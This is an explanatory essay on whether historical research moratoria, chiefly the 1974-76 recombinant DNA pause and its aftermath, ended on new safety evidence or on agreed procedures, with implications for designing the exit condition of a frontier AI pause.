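# Did past research and technology moratoria end on new safety evidence or on agreed procedures, and what does that mean for ending an AI pause?

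## How to tell what ended a moratorium

A moratorium, or pause, is a temporary halt to an activity, voluntary or ordered, that its backers intend to end once some condition is met. Scientists have called moratoria on their own experiments, and governments have imposed them on nuclear licensing and on research with dangerous pathogens. In recent years, researchers and campaigners have proposed pausing work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

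Someone has to decide when a paused activity may resume, and earlier moratoria are the obvious guide. Several of the best known ended when guidelines, a review body or licensing requirements were in place. People dispute whether anyone had learned much about the danger by then, and the answer affects how to write an AI pause. If earlier pauses ended because researchers found the danger to be small, a drafter can make such a finding the condition for resuming and have some hope of seeing it met. If they ended because the parties agreed on rules, a condition that requires a finding may go unmet for years, or officials may drop it as pressure to resume builds. If the condition requires only rules, the risk is that the activity restarts when nobody understands the danger any better than when it stopped.

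### Terms

The *exit condition* of a pause is what must be true, or who must decide, before the halted activity may resume. The *original hazard* is the specific harm people gave as the reason for the pause when it began. If scientists stopped an experiment because altered bacteria might infect laboratory workers, infection is the original hazard, even if the public is arguing about patents instead by the time work restarts.

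During a pause, people may find new safety evidence, add safeguards or reach a procedural settlement, and accounts of how pauses ended tend to conflate the three. *New safety evidence* means findings made during the pause that raise or lower the estimate of how likely or how bad the original hazard is. An *added safeguard* is a physical or technical measure that lowers risk without establishing how large the original hazard was. A *procedural settlement* is agreement on rules, a review body or a licensing process under which the activity may resume, whether or not anyone understands the hazard better.

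Suppose, hypothetically, that experts put the yearly chance of a serious leak from a laboratory somewhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. The laboratory then installs an airlock that stops nine leaks out of ten, so the range moves to between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The risk is ten times lower, but the experts still disagree by a factor of 100 because they have learned nothing new about how often leaks begin. An experiment showing that the original risk was 1 in 10,000 would be new safety evidence, and it would provide that evidence without changing the laboratory. Setting up a committee with the power to license laboratories that have airlocks and close the others would be a procedural settlement, and the committee could start work without knowing which end of the range is correct.

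Real cases mix new safety evidence with agreed procedures. Recombinant DNA is made by joining DNA from different organisms, and it is usually copied inside bacteria. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the American guidelines under which research on it went ahead. For some experiments, the guidelines required a weakened strain of bacteria, of which about one cell in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. This added safeguard was part of the agreed procedures. It made exposure far less likely but left open whether the foreign genes would have hurt anybody.

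Pauses can also end in ways that have little to do with either evidence or rules. A halt may expire without being renewed. Enough participants may defect that the rest see no point in holding out. Or a government may decide that it needs what it stopped. *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?* (Vallverdú, 2005) gives an example from the long dispute over the sweetener saccharin. European governments that had banned saccharin put it back on sale in both world wars, when sugar ran short, and bans returned in the years between. These were prohibitions, not moratoria, but the sugar shortages explain their end better than new safety evidence does.

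### The three cases

The main evidence in what follows comes from three fields.

The voluntary moratorium on recombinant DNA research came first. A group of scientists called for it in a letter that *Science* published on 26 July 1974. In February 1975, participants in a conference at Asilomar, California, recommended that work resume under strict guidelines, which the US National Institutes of Health issued in the summer of 1976.

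The second case is reactor licensing. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down on 28 March 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped granting operating licenses to new reactors. It began granting them again in 1980.

Gain-of-function research, here meaning experiments expected to make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful, was paused twice. Influenza researchers paused voluntarily from January 2012 to January 2013. The US government withheld funding for certain experiments from October 2014 to December 2017.

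### Four questions and a check

To find out what ended a pause, put these questions to the record:

1. What did the people who imposed the pause write down as its end?
2. What reasons did the people who lifted it give in writing?
3. What did anyone know about the original hazard on the last day that nobody knew on the first?
4. Which parts of the hazard were still open on the last day, and when did researchers settle them, if they ever did?

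The exit condition is best taken from a moratorium's original wording, because later summaries tend to tidy it and its meaning can depend on a single verb. According to the National Library of Medicine, the scientists of 1974 wanted a halt until an international conference could assess the hazards and until there were procedures for containing them. A conference can assess a hazard in four days by pooling what its members already think, so "assess" need not mean running new experiments, though it sounds like a call for evidence. Some moratoria have no exit condition, which in practice leaves the decision to end them with whoever imposed them.

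People write their reasons for lifting a pause with an audience in mind, so those reasons should be weighed as testimony. An agency that expects a lawsuit has reason to emphasize the steps it followed, and scientists who want public trust have reason to emphasize studies. Such statements deserve the most weight when they go against the writer's interest. A study deserves more weight if it supports the operative paragraph of an order than if it appears only in the background section. If work resumed and nobody ever wrote a document lifting the pause, it is more likely that the pause expired or that people stopped complying with it.

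The hardest thing to establish is what people learned during the moratorium. The way to do it is to compare two dated lists of what was known, one for the first day and one for the last. A finding belongs on the second list only if the people deciding could have known about it. Results showing that an airlock works belong under added safeguards instead. Old data reread by a new committee also stay off the second list, unless the rereading changed someone's estimate. It also matters which harm a finding concerns. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports that the roughly 2 million people around the plant received, on average, about 1 millirem of radiation above the usual background, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. This is good evidence of how much harm the accident did, but weak evidence of how bad another partial meltdown might be, and hardly any evidence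 of how likely the operators of the next reactor were to have one.

Asking which questions were still open when a pause ended helps avoid the assumption that the people who lifted it already knew what was learned later, such as that the danger was small. The National Library of Medicine's history places the reassuring experience with recombinant DNA "within a few years" after the guidelines, so that experience cannot have persuaded anyone to issue them. If researchers settled a question only after work had resumed, they may have needed that work to settle it, in which case a longer pause would have delayed the answer.

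The answers to these questions are documents and dates, which do not establish a cause. A finding and a set of rules can arrive in the same month, and only one of them may have mattered. A counterfactual check is therefore also needed. It involves considering whether the pause would still have ended at about the same time with the procedure but without the findings, and then whether it would have with the findings but without the procedure.

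One way to tell what ended a moratorium is to ask whether it would have ended with agreed procedures but no new safety evidence, and whether it would have ended with new evidence but no agreed procedures. If it would have ended only with the procedures, the procedures ended it. If it would have ended only with the evidence, the evidence ended it. If it would have continued in both cases, it needed both to end. If it would have ended in both cases, the cause is harder to identify. Perhaps either was enough, or perhaps neither mattered and an election or an expiry date ended it.

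Nobody can rerun a moratorium with the new evidence or the agreed procedure removed to see whether it still ends, but the historical record sometimes comes close to such a test. A draft of the lifting order may predate the study that supposedly justified it. Minutes may show what board members said they would insist on. Another country may have had the same findings but no procedure, and either kept its moratorium or never had one. Without evidence of this kind, the cause is unknown, even if the dates look suggestive.

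### An invented example

Suppose a valley's water board halts drilling for geothermal heat on 1 March, after a geologist warns that it could set off an earthquake strong enough to crack a dam. The board orders the halt to last until studies show that drilling cannot cause a damaging earthquake. In September the board settles on a permit system that will require companies to place sensors around each well and stop pumping whenever the sensors detect a tremor above magnitude 2. In November surveyors find that the fault under the dam is shorter than the maps showed, which lowers the largest plausible earthquake from magnitude 6 to magnitude 5. The board lifts the halt on 1 December and gives the permit system as its only reason. No one will know how often drilling causes tremors until the companies have four years of sensor records.

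The answers conflict. Under the order that began the halt, it could end only on a finding, but the order that ended it rested on a procedure. By the last day, the board had learned something new about how bad the hazard could be, but it would learn nothing new about how likely the hazard was for another four years. A historian who read the first order and the survey could conclude in good faith that new scientific evidence reopened the valley, while one who read only the last order would credit the procedure.

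The minutes show that the board had a draft order to lift the halt in October, before the survey came in, and that most members would have refused to reopen without permits whatever the surveyors found. With the permits in place, drilling would have resumed even without the survey. So the halt ended on an agreement on procedure, even though the board had promised to wait for a finding and a relevant one did arrive. The finding it had promised to wait for was unattainable anyway, since no study could show that drilling *cannot* cause a damaging earthquake.

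If the surveyors had found the fault to be longer than the maps showed, the board might well have torn up its draft. So the halt could have ended without good news, but perhaps not despite bad news, and these are separate counterfactuals. A board that looks for trouble and finds none has learned something, even if it would have gone ahead without looking. Under the check, this would count as a procedural ending, as it would if the board had never commissioned a survey, but having the survey is clearly better for people living downstream.

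### Closure in the study of scientific controversies

Philosophers and sociologists faced much the same problem when they studied how scientific disputes end, which they call closure. Engelhardt and Caplan's *Scientific controversies* (1987) brought together scholars from the sciences and humanities to sketch a theory of closure and work through cases. The book grew out of a project that, according to Vallverdú, ran from 1978 to 1982 and involved more than thirty people.

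In *Ethical theory and the problem of closure*, the first chapter of the volume, the philosopher Tom Beauchamp (1987) objects that people use "closure" both for disputes that reach a final resolution and for disputes that stop short of one. He treats closure as an outcome, and the processes that lead to it as a separate question. He distinguishes five senses of the word. The first two columns of the table follow Vallverdú's summary of these senses, and the third applies each to a pause.

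| Type of closure | How the dispute ends | What it would look like in a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | Evidence and reasoning settle the question | Experiments show that the original hazard is negligible, and work resumes for that reason |
| Consensus | The parties accept the results so far as sufficient, without a decisive argument | Most specialists come to think the danger small, though no single study has shown it |
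| Procedural | The parties have followed steps designed beforehand to end the dispute | A review body completes the process that the order laid down, and permits the work |
| Natural death | People turn to other problems and leave this one unanswered | Nobody enforces or renews the halt, and researchers drift back |
| Negotiation | The parties strike a deal that suits their scientific and social aims | Laboratories accept limits on some experiments in exchange for restarting the rest |

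The most important distinction for moratoria is between procedural closure and closure by sound argument. Someone who comes to a dispute after an argument has closed it can check the result by going over the evidence. After procedural closure, they can check only that the parties followed the steps, and the hazard may be as uncertain as before. Vallverdú adds that whether everyone involved accepts a procedural ending is a separate question.

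"Procedural settlement", as defined earlier, is broader than Beauchamp's procedural closure, which requires steps that the parties designed in advance. People who call a pause in a hurry seldom have such steps. They work out the rules during the pause, so their settlement is closer to a negotiation that produces a procedure. The distinction will matter for drafting a pause, because interested parties can more easily bend a process toward a restart if they write it during the pause than if it already existed.

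Some endings fit none of the five rows well. Vallverdú proposes a "mimetic" closure, in which one authority adopts another's result without checking it. When American regulators banned the sweetener cyclamate in 1969, the authorities in Sweden and Finland were preparing to follow within 72 hours, without having run their own tests. A pause could end the same way, with one country reopening because another has, even though it has learned nothing new. Vallverdú also discusses two sociologists, Allan Mazur and Wiebe Bijker. Mazur held that a public controversy closes once a political position is settled, whether or not scientists have resolved it. Bijker described closure by redefining the problem. For a pause, that might mean narrowing the class of risky experiments until most laboratories fall outside it, so that most of the people it had stopped could return to work while the halt formally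 continued.

A deeper objection in this literature comes from sociologists such as David Bloor and Harry Collins, who see no clear division between science and society. On their view, scientists accept even sound arguments through a social process, so it makes little sense to ask whether evidence *or* agreement ended a pause. The test still works if they are right, because it depends on when findings appeared and whether the people deciding changed their estimates in response. A historian can establish both without ruling on why scientists came to believe what they did.

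A moratorium and the dispute behind it can end years apart. Vallverdú reports that the philosopher Ronald Giere noted that a scientific controversy may continue after the parties have agreed on official procedures for the research. Lifting a pause at that point moves the dispute into the body that reviews the research.

### A procedure can lower risk

A moratorium that ended on agreed procedures did not necessarily end too early, because new procedures can address the causes of an accident. During the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve stuck open while the control-room instruments showed it closed. The staff did not realize that the reactor was losing coolant, so they cut back the emergency cooling water, and the core overheated. Much of what the NRC changed afterward concerned people and routines. It revamped operator training and staffing requirements. Plants now test their emergency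 plans in drills several times a year, and at least two NRC inspectors live near each plant and work only there.

Training operators to recognize a loss of coolant addresses one of the causes of the accident. It does so whether the yearly chance of a meltdown is high or low, so nobody has to measure that chance first. The NRC says the changes reduced the risk to the public. It is judging its own work and doesn't say how much the risk fell, but it is easy to see how the training would reduce it.

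Procedures can also produce the evidence that was missing when the pause ended. NRC inspectors contribute their observations to a periodic public report on each operator. According to the National Library of Medicine, the recombinant DNA guidelines included a provision for amending them as researchers gained experience. Monitoring and reporting by a license holder, when the license requires them, may produce more evidence about a hazard than the pause did.

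Some questions may only be answerable by a procedure. An experiment cannot determine how much risk a town should bear for a cure that will mostly benefit other people. Benjamin Gregg, of the University of Texas at Austin, argues that political decisions on bioethical questions cannot be "correct" but can be "procedurally legitimate", and proposes combining expert committees with deliberative democracy to make them so. His argument is a fair defense of ending a moratorium by agreed procedure when the open question is how much risk to tolerate. It does not apply to the size of the hazard, which is a factual matter that a committee can get wrong even if it deliberates fairly.

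Classifying the end of a moratorium as a "procedural settlement" doesn't establish whether the procedure lowered the risk. For that, one has to look at what the procedure made people do differently, and whether its reviewers could refuse an application and ever did. Requiring a trained operator to watch a working gauge lowers the risk, but having applicants sign a form and then carry on as they did before the halt does not.

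## Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976: how research resumed

In the early 1970s, biologists usually copied foreign DNA by joining it to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry outside their chromosome, and putting the plasmid into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The foreign DNA multiplied along with the bacteria. But some strains of *E. coli* live in the human intestine, where they can swap genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. The scientists who called the 1974 moratorium feared that a laboratory bacterium carrying tumor virus genes or antibiotic resistance genes would get into someone's gut and settle there or pass the genes on.

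The worry began with one project, which *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes from records and interviews. Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1975 to 1981, so he took part in the later events he describes. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, heard about the project and telephoned Berg to object to putting such a hybrid into a bacterium that grows in people. Berg postponed that part of the work.

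Before the moratorium began, virologists already had some reassuring evidence about SV40. The virus had contaminated early polio vaccine, and millions of people had received it. Experts who reviewed the available information in January 1973 saw no sign of a change in the rate or type of cancer among them. This evidence concerned exposure to the virus, however, and nobody had studied people whose gut bacteria were copying its genes.

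The microbiologist Norton Zinder recalled that most of the scientists doing the new work came from biochemistry or molecular biology and did not know the usual ways to avoid infecting themselves (quoted in Peterson, 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). Some still moved cultures by sucking them into a pipette, with a cotton plug between the liquid and their mouths.

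### The letter of July 1974

Eleven scientists, with Berg as chairman, began the moratorium with a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. Type 1 meant making plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. Type 2 meant linking DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other DNA that copies itself. Many animal cells contain sequences that resemble those of tumor viruses, so the signers also asked scientists to weigh carefully any plan to join ordinary animal DNA to plasmids, but they did not ask them to defer such work.

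They also asked the NIH director to consider setting up an advisory committee to oversee experiments evaluating the hazards, develop ways to limit the spread of the molecules, and write guidelines. They called for an international meeting early in 1975 to review progress and discuss how to deal with the risks.

The letter gives two different conditions for ending the deferral. Near the beginning, the signers wanted it to last until the hazards had been "better evaluated" or until there were adequate methods for preventing spread. At the end, they promised not to start the experiments until people had made "attempts" to evaluate the hazards and had in some way resolved the outstanding questions. Under the opening wording, a good enough safeguard would end the pause even if nobody learned anything about the danger. A failed attempt at evaluation might meet the closing condition, provided that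 something resolved the open questions. The signers did not name anyone to decide whether either condition had been met.

Later summaries changed the condition for ending the moratorium. The National Library of Medicine's version, quoted earlier, requires both assessment and containment, which makes it stricter than the opening sentence of the Berg letter. NIH (1976), in the press release that accompanied its guidelines, described a moratorium that was to last until an international meeting could convene to consider the hazards. Under that description, holding the meeting was enough to meet the condition.

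### Four days at Asilomar

The meeting opened on 24 February 1975 at a conference center in Pacific Grove, California. About 150 molecular biologists attended, and Berg had made the final decision on whom to invite.

The panel on plasmids proposed an elaborate classification of experiments, and some of the audience resented it. Ephraim Anderson, who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal infection for Britain's Public Health Laboratory Service, asked which panel members had handled organisms that could cause an epidemic. They admitted they had too little experience. James Watson, who had signed the letter seven months before, called for an end to the moratorium without the panel's categorical restrictions. Maxine Singer, one of the organizers, immediately asked him what had changed since then, and Fredrickson records no answer.

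The experiments suspected of being dangerous were also the ones most likely to show whether they were. Philippe Kourilsky of the Pasteur Institute in Paris later described the participants as shut inside circles of ignorance, and asked how anyone could find out the truth "without experimenting . . . without taking a minimum of risk". If Kourilsky was right, a moratorium on every informative experiment cannot end on evidence from those experiments. But people were already learning how well laboratory bacteria survive in the gut, which did not require inserting any tumor genes. They could also have done a few of the doubtful experiments in a maximum-security laboratory while everyone else waited.

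Sydney Brenner, from Cambridge in England, offered the participants a way to proceed by leading a session on designing bacteria and plasmids that could not survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would do less harm. A group of specialists on phages (viruses that infect bacteria) stayed up that night and by morning had designed a safer phage on paper.

On the third evening, lawyers spoke about negligence, liability and the possible role of the US secretary of labor. By Fredrickson's account, this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had begun. On the last morning, Brenner proposed a vote on the statement that work should proceed with appropriate safeguards and that "the pause is over". Berg recorded an overwhelming consensus. Only four or five people, including Watson, voted against the organizers' provisional statement as a whole.

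Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, wrote that ignorance had compelled the participants to be cautious, and that estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They recommended matching the strength of containment to the estimated risk, whatever scale of risk people agreed on. They also listed experiments to put off, including copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes and DNA containing toxin genes. NIH's new advisory committee met immediately after the conference and proposed using these recommendations as interim rules, and NIH accepted the proposal.

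### How the guidelines sorted experiments

NIH issued its own guidelines on 23 June 1976, effective the same day. Like the Asilomar rules, they assigned containment by what the Congressional Research Service (1982) calls "perceived hypothetical risk", but they were stricter. They were mandatory only for research that NIH supported.

According to Singer's (1977) *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, every permitted experiment with *E. coli* needed both a physical containment level, from P1 to P4, and a biological one, from EK1 to EK3. P1 was ordinary good practice in a microbiology laboratory. P2 added some precautions, and P3 required lower air pressure than in the rest of the building, so that air would leak in rather than out. P4 required an isolated facility with airlocks and showers, like those built for the deadliest known microbes.

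The biological levels concerned the host. EK1 allowed the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which the guidelines described as unlikely to spread after a small accident. EK2 required the weakened bacteria described earlier, which might depend on nutrients they would not find outside the laboratory or be sensitive to bile salts. EK3 required tests in animals or people to confirm that an EK2 system was as weak as it had appeared in the laboratory.

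In January 1977, the NIH guidelines would have allowed a university biologist to use an NIH grant to try Berg's postponed idea of copying SV40 DNA in *E. coli*, but only under P4 with EK2. The guidelines banned experiments with tumor viruses that the National Cancer Institute rated as moderate risk, but the institute rated SV40 as low risk. For DNA from an animal virus, the guidelines required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3, and nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system for certification.

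At this point the biologist would probably have been unable to proceed for lack of a P4 facility. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) put the number of American facilities that might meet the P4 requirements at fewer than 30, and the cost of a new one with two small laboratory rooms at about $750,000. If the biologist did have access to a P4 facility, they would estimate the hazard in the grant application, the university's biohazards committee would certify the facilities, and NIH's scientific reviewers would make their own assessment of the containment. After copying the viral DNA and showing that the copies contained no harmful regions, the team could move down to P3 with EK2.

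Research could resume without anyone knowing how dangerous SV40 genes were in a gut bacterium. The drafters guessed at the risk, set containment high in case they were wrong, and gave researchers a way to lower it by producing evidence about their own material.

The same procedure treated different experiments very differently, as three examples show.

| Experiment with *E. coli* as host | Letter, July 1974 | Asilomar, February 1975 | NIH, June 1976 |
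|---|---|---|---|
| Copying SV40 DNA | Defer | Moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened host | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Copying random fragments of chicken DNA | Weigh carefully | Moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened host | P3 with EK2 |
| Inserting the gene for diphtheria toxin | Defer | Defer | Banned |

The moratorium on the toxin gene did not end in either year. In 1974 a careful biologist could go ahead with the chicken experiment, but after Asilomar it needed a weakened host, and the organizers expected suitable ones only "in the near future". The vote that ended the pause therefore put that experiment on hold until a suitable host was available.

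### What people knew, and when

In July 1974 the signers acknowledged that there were few experimental data on the hazards of hybrid molecules and that their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

By February 1975, Anderson and another British researcher, William Smith, had studied what happens to K-12 in the human gut after people swallow it. They presented their evidence at Asilomar and published it in *Nature* that June. According to Fredrickson, it indicated a low risk that K-12 would pass plasmids to other intestinal bacteria. The 1976 guidelines reflected what was by then known about the strain. It does not usually settle in a normal bowel or multiply much there, but it survives the passage through. It could therefore still transfer a plasmid on the way, though available data suggested that this would be rare with the right plasmid. K-12 might behave differently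 in people taking antibiotics or suffering from certain digestive conditions, so the drafters advised them to avoid the work until they recovered.

The feeding studies count as new safety evidence because they bear on how likely laboratory genes were to spread. They did not show what a tumor-virus gene would do after spreading. Participants at the meeting where the results were presented also approved a statement in which Berg and colleagues wrote that little was known about how laboratory strains survive outside the laboratory, and nothing about whether bacteria carrying DNA from higher organisms could infect animals. The organizers evidently did not think the feeding studies had settled the matter.

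Other evidence from the period was less comforting. Some had hoped that bacteria would copy genes from more complex organisms but be unable to use them, so that many of the feared proteins would never appear. By the summer of 1976, NIH was reporting an experiment in which yeast DNA had apparently enabled *E. coli* to grow without a nutrient it had previously needed. This was the first suggestion that a gene from a more complex organism might work in a bacterium. It made one route to harm somewhat more plausible, though it did not show that the hybrids were harmful, and the guidelines stayed in force.

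The weakened strain chi-1776 was an added safeguard, so tests of how rarely it survives don't count as evidence about the original hazard. Roy Curtiss, at the University of Alabama, led its development after publicly promising to stop his own type 1 experiments. NIH had not certified the strain when the guidelines came into force, so the guidelines required a safeguard for many experiments before NIH had approved a way to provide it. By January 1977 NIH had certified the strain for use with two plasmids at the EK2 level.

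NIH's own risk calculation lacked estimates for the steps that would lead from an established organism to harm. For a hypothetical low-risk experiment, its staff put the chance that an organism escapes at 1 in 100, that it survives at 1 in 10,000, and that it becomes established at 1 in a million, for a combined chance of one in a trillion. They had no basis for estimating the remaining steps, such as whether the organism would make enough of a harmful protein to hurt anyone, so they assumed that each was certain. They added that the result must be compared with the number of organisms grown. A liter of dense bacterial culture can hold about a trillion cells, so at that scale the calculation does not rule out harm. Its most reassuring estimates concerned escape and survival, which containment could change.

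### Why the guidelines came before the environmental review

Under American law, a federal agency was supposed to finish studying the environmental effects of a major action before taking it. NIH accepted that its guidelines were a major action, but issued them while the study was still under way. The draft study came out in September 1976 and the final version in October 1977, about sixteen months after the guidelines took effect.

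In the draft, NIH argued against waiting because organisms were more likely to escape without the guidelines, and because prompt action would encourage scientists outside its authority to adopt the same rules. Both reasons support having a procedure, whatever the size of the hazard. NIH also acknowledged that there was little experience with the experiments, and that confidence in the guidelines rested "essentially upon the judgment of scientists".

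Fredrickson wrote more bluntly in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that delay was never an alternative, because the agreements made at Asilomar were "losing their hold on the scientists" and local opponents were threatening to regulate or prohibit the research. He said NIH needed binding rules before voluntary compliance broke down. His account deserves weight because an official defending a safety decision would have found it more convenient to say that the science had become clearer.

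There is a good argument that NIH was right to issue its guidelines before the review. They were stricter than the interim rules they replaced, so waiting would have left researchers working under the looser rules for longer. But this argument holds only if work had already resumed, so it depends on when the moratorium ended.

### Did the pause end in 1975 or 1976?

The simplest date for the end of the moratorium is 27 February 1975, when the participants at Asilomar voted that it was over. Laboratories acted on the vote, and when NIH planned how to introduce its guidelines, it had to provide for clones that researchers had already made under the Asilomar rules. A case can also be made for June 1976, because the Asilomar recommendations were provisional and adopted by a show of hands, and no public authority took responsibility for detailed rules until then.

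If the pause ended in 1975, it ended when the voters agreed to match containment to risk, before anyone had worked out the detailed rules. They were also counting on weakened bacteria that did not yet exist. If it ended in 1976, the procedure was much more developed. NIH's committee had gone through three versions of the guidelines, one of which a new subcommittee revised after most of the critics who wrote in about it thought it too lax. NIH had held a public hearing. The committee also had the K-12 findings, which supported its decision to allow the ordinary strain in experiments it considered less risky.

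The counterfactual check gives the same result for both dates, though less certainly for the later one. Without the feeding studies, the vote at Asilomar would very probably have gone the same way, because the organizers justified their recommendations by how little they knew. With the feeding studies but no rules, the pause would probably have continued, since Watson wanted to drop the categorical restrictions and few others opposed the statement that contained them. By 1976 the evidence mattered more to the content of the rules, and a worse result for K-12 might have forced the committee to choose another host. That would have delayed many experiments but probably would not have brought back a general halt.

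The evidence did not settle whether any experiments should be banned, as a partial comparison with Britain shows. Britain's working party drew up rules in the same period, with access to much the same published science. According to Singer, it did not specifically prohibit any experiments, whereas NIH banned several kinds.

A procedural settlement ended the moratorium, whichever end date one uses. Experiments like the SV40 and chicken ones were an important exception. Under the rules, this work could begin once a sufficiently weak host was available, so its start date depended on a technical result that people could check. This was close to the safeguard condition in the opening of the 1974 letter.

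When the research resumed, nobody knew whether a bacterium carrying tumor-virus DNA could give an animal cancer, which was the central question about the original hazard. Researchers began to find out only after 1976, using a mouse virus called polyoma, and NIH loosened its rules from January 1979.

### The charge that scientists settled it among themselves

On the third day at Asilomar, the participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists. Its signers, who included molecular biologists from Harvard and MIT, did not believe that their profession could regulate the work wisely on its own. They wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had ways to take part. The participants did not formally discuss the letter.

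The historian Sheldon Krimsky later listed the conference's faults as a policymaking process, including how the organizers selected participants, limited the subjects for discussion and handled dissent. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* reports a different objection from the biochemist Erwin Chargaff, who saw an irreconcilable conflict of interest in letting the agency that paid for most of the research also regulate it.

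Scientists largely wrote the NIH guidelines themselves. David Hogness, whose laboratory was putting fruit-fly DNA into plasmids, had signed the 1974 letter and then chaired the subcommittee that drafted the first version. In July 1976, nearly all the members of the NIH committee were scientists, and one came from a school of public affairs. NIH brought in advisers on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment for the public hearing in February 1976, but Fredrickson says the changes that followed mainly added administrative structure. He conceded that the drafters had also needed more advice from experts on infection, who could have told them how improbable it was that K-12 would become an epidemic germ. A wider group that included such experts might have written looser rules.

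Fredrickson argues that scientists faced "real questions of theoretical risks", paused, and then went ahead cautiously, which he thinks is the right response whenever a risk is uncertain. He also insists that nobody judge Asilomar by the later absence of harm, since the participants could not have known of it. Berg's defense is more practical. According to the National Library of Medicine, he suggested that recombinant DNA technology may owe much of its success to scientists' early willingness to err on the side of caution. Both men defend the pause as a reasonable way to act without having measured the danger, and neither argues that such a measurement ended it. Their case is strong, at least for experiments with good containment, but it does not answer Chargaff's objection, which was about who should decide.

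### Cambridge, Massachusetts

The city council of Cambridge, home to Harvard and MIT, made its own decision about when the work could resume. In July 1976, about two weeks after NIH issued its guidelines, the council voted for a moratorium on the experiments that needed the higher levels of containment. It appointed a review board of local residents to study the question. In February 1977, after the board had reported, the council passed an ordinance that let the work proceed under the NIH guidelines with additional local conditions. A Cambridge Biohazards Committee was to visit laboratories and review the containment for proposed experiments.

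Cambridge comes close to a natural experiment on whether new evidence or agreed procedures ended the halt. Its residents had the same scientific findings as people in every other American university town, but for seven months its laboratories did not run experiments that NIH allowed elsewhere. The difference was that the city council considered NIH's procedure insufficient and wanted one that gave the city a say. During the halt NIH certified chi-1776, which improved the safeguards, but nobody had yet reported a test of whether bacteria carrying tumor-virus DNA could harm an animal. The research resumed once the city had its own rules and its own committee.

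Residents with no grants at stake considered the same uncertainty and also ended their halt by agreeing on rules, although they differed from the scientists over who should enforce them. Their decision weakens the suspicion that molecular biologists chose to end their own halt that way only because it suited them.

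## Recombinant DNA after 1976: the risk experiments came later

The 1976 guidelines let recombinant DNA research go ahead before anyone had tested whether a bacterium carrying tumor virus DNA could harm an animal. Virologists at NIH began planning such a test that summer but did not publish the results until 1979. By then NIH had relaxed its rules once, relying on other evidence and expert judgment.

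### Testing a tumor virus in mice

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH led the study, with Mark Israel, Hardy Chan and colleagues. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumors in rodents, into *E. coli*, exposed animals to the bacteria and checked them for infection. Polyoma suited the purpose because it does not appear to infect people and a tiny dose is enough to infect a mouse. Even a rare escape of working viral DNA from the bacteria therefore had a fair chance of causing a detectable infection.

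The team compared polyoma virus with its bare DNA, with that DNA joined to a plasmid or a phage, and with live bacteria carrying the joined DNA. In the plasmid experiments, the live bacteria did not infect the mice when swallowed or injected. This was the most reassuring result because the test most closely resembled the accident scientists had feared in 1974.

But some of the joined molecules did infect mice when the researchers took them out of the bacteria and injected them. In the phage experiments, the infectious molecules had two copies of the viral DNA end to end, from which a mouse's cells can recover one unbroken copy. They were still far less infectious than the virus. Injected recombinant DNA also caused some tumors in newborn hamsters, which can develop tumors from polyoma even when the virus does not multiply in them. So joining viral DNA to bacterial DNA had not made it harmless.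 The mice that received live bacteria seem to have stayed well because little or none of the DNA got from the bacteria into their cells.

The study meets the definition of new safety evidence used here, except that it came four years after the vote at Asilomar. It tested one virus in one species of bacterium, and a negative result in a limited number of mice can only set an upper limit on a risk. The result also doesn't apply to bacteria that might harm people by making a toxin or a hormone.

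In May 1977 opponents asked a federal court to block the test. According to Fredrickson, the court refused in March 1978, after finding that NIH had taken "a hard look" at the consequences of such experiments. Putting tumor virus DNA into *E. coli* was one of the experiments the 1974 letter had asked scientists to defer, so anyone who feared the research had the same reason to fear a test of its dangers. Kourilsky had seen this difficulty at Asilomar, and in the preface to a later memoir Fredrickson concedes that the conference's rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks".

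### Falmouth and Ascot

While the polyoma study was still under way, NIH consulted infection experts. A group of them met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 to review what was known about K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. According to *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, a 1983 account by NIH official Bernard Talbot, they reached a consensus that K-12 is harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA cannot turn it into a pathogen.

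They drew on old data as well as new. The feeding studies presented at Asilomar had suggested that K-12 seldom settles in the human gut. Researchers had also tried and failed to make K-12 cause disease by giving it genes from bacteria that do. If adding genes that cause disease in a close relative does not make K-12 dangerous, a random piece of fruit-fly DNA is very unlikely to. Still, "cannot" is a strong conclusion to draw from a series of failed attempts. The consensus was also narrower than the 1974 letter. It dealt with whether K-12 itself could become an epidemic germ, and left more doubt about whether K-12 might pass its new genes to a hardier strain on its way through the gut.

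The Falmouth meeting did not cover viruses in depth. At NIH's December 1977 hearing on its proposed revisions, critics severely challenged some of the containment levels, and NIH called further meetings of specialists on viruses and plant pathogens. The European Molecular Biology Organization co-sponsored the virus meeting, held at Ascot, England, from 27 to 29 January 1978. Its participants concluded that copying viral DNA in K-12 was no more dangerous than working with the virus itself, and in most cases less dangerous.

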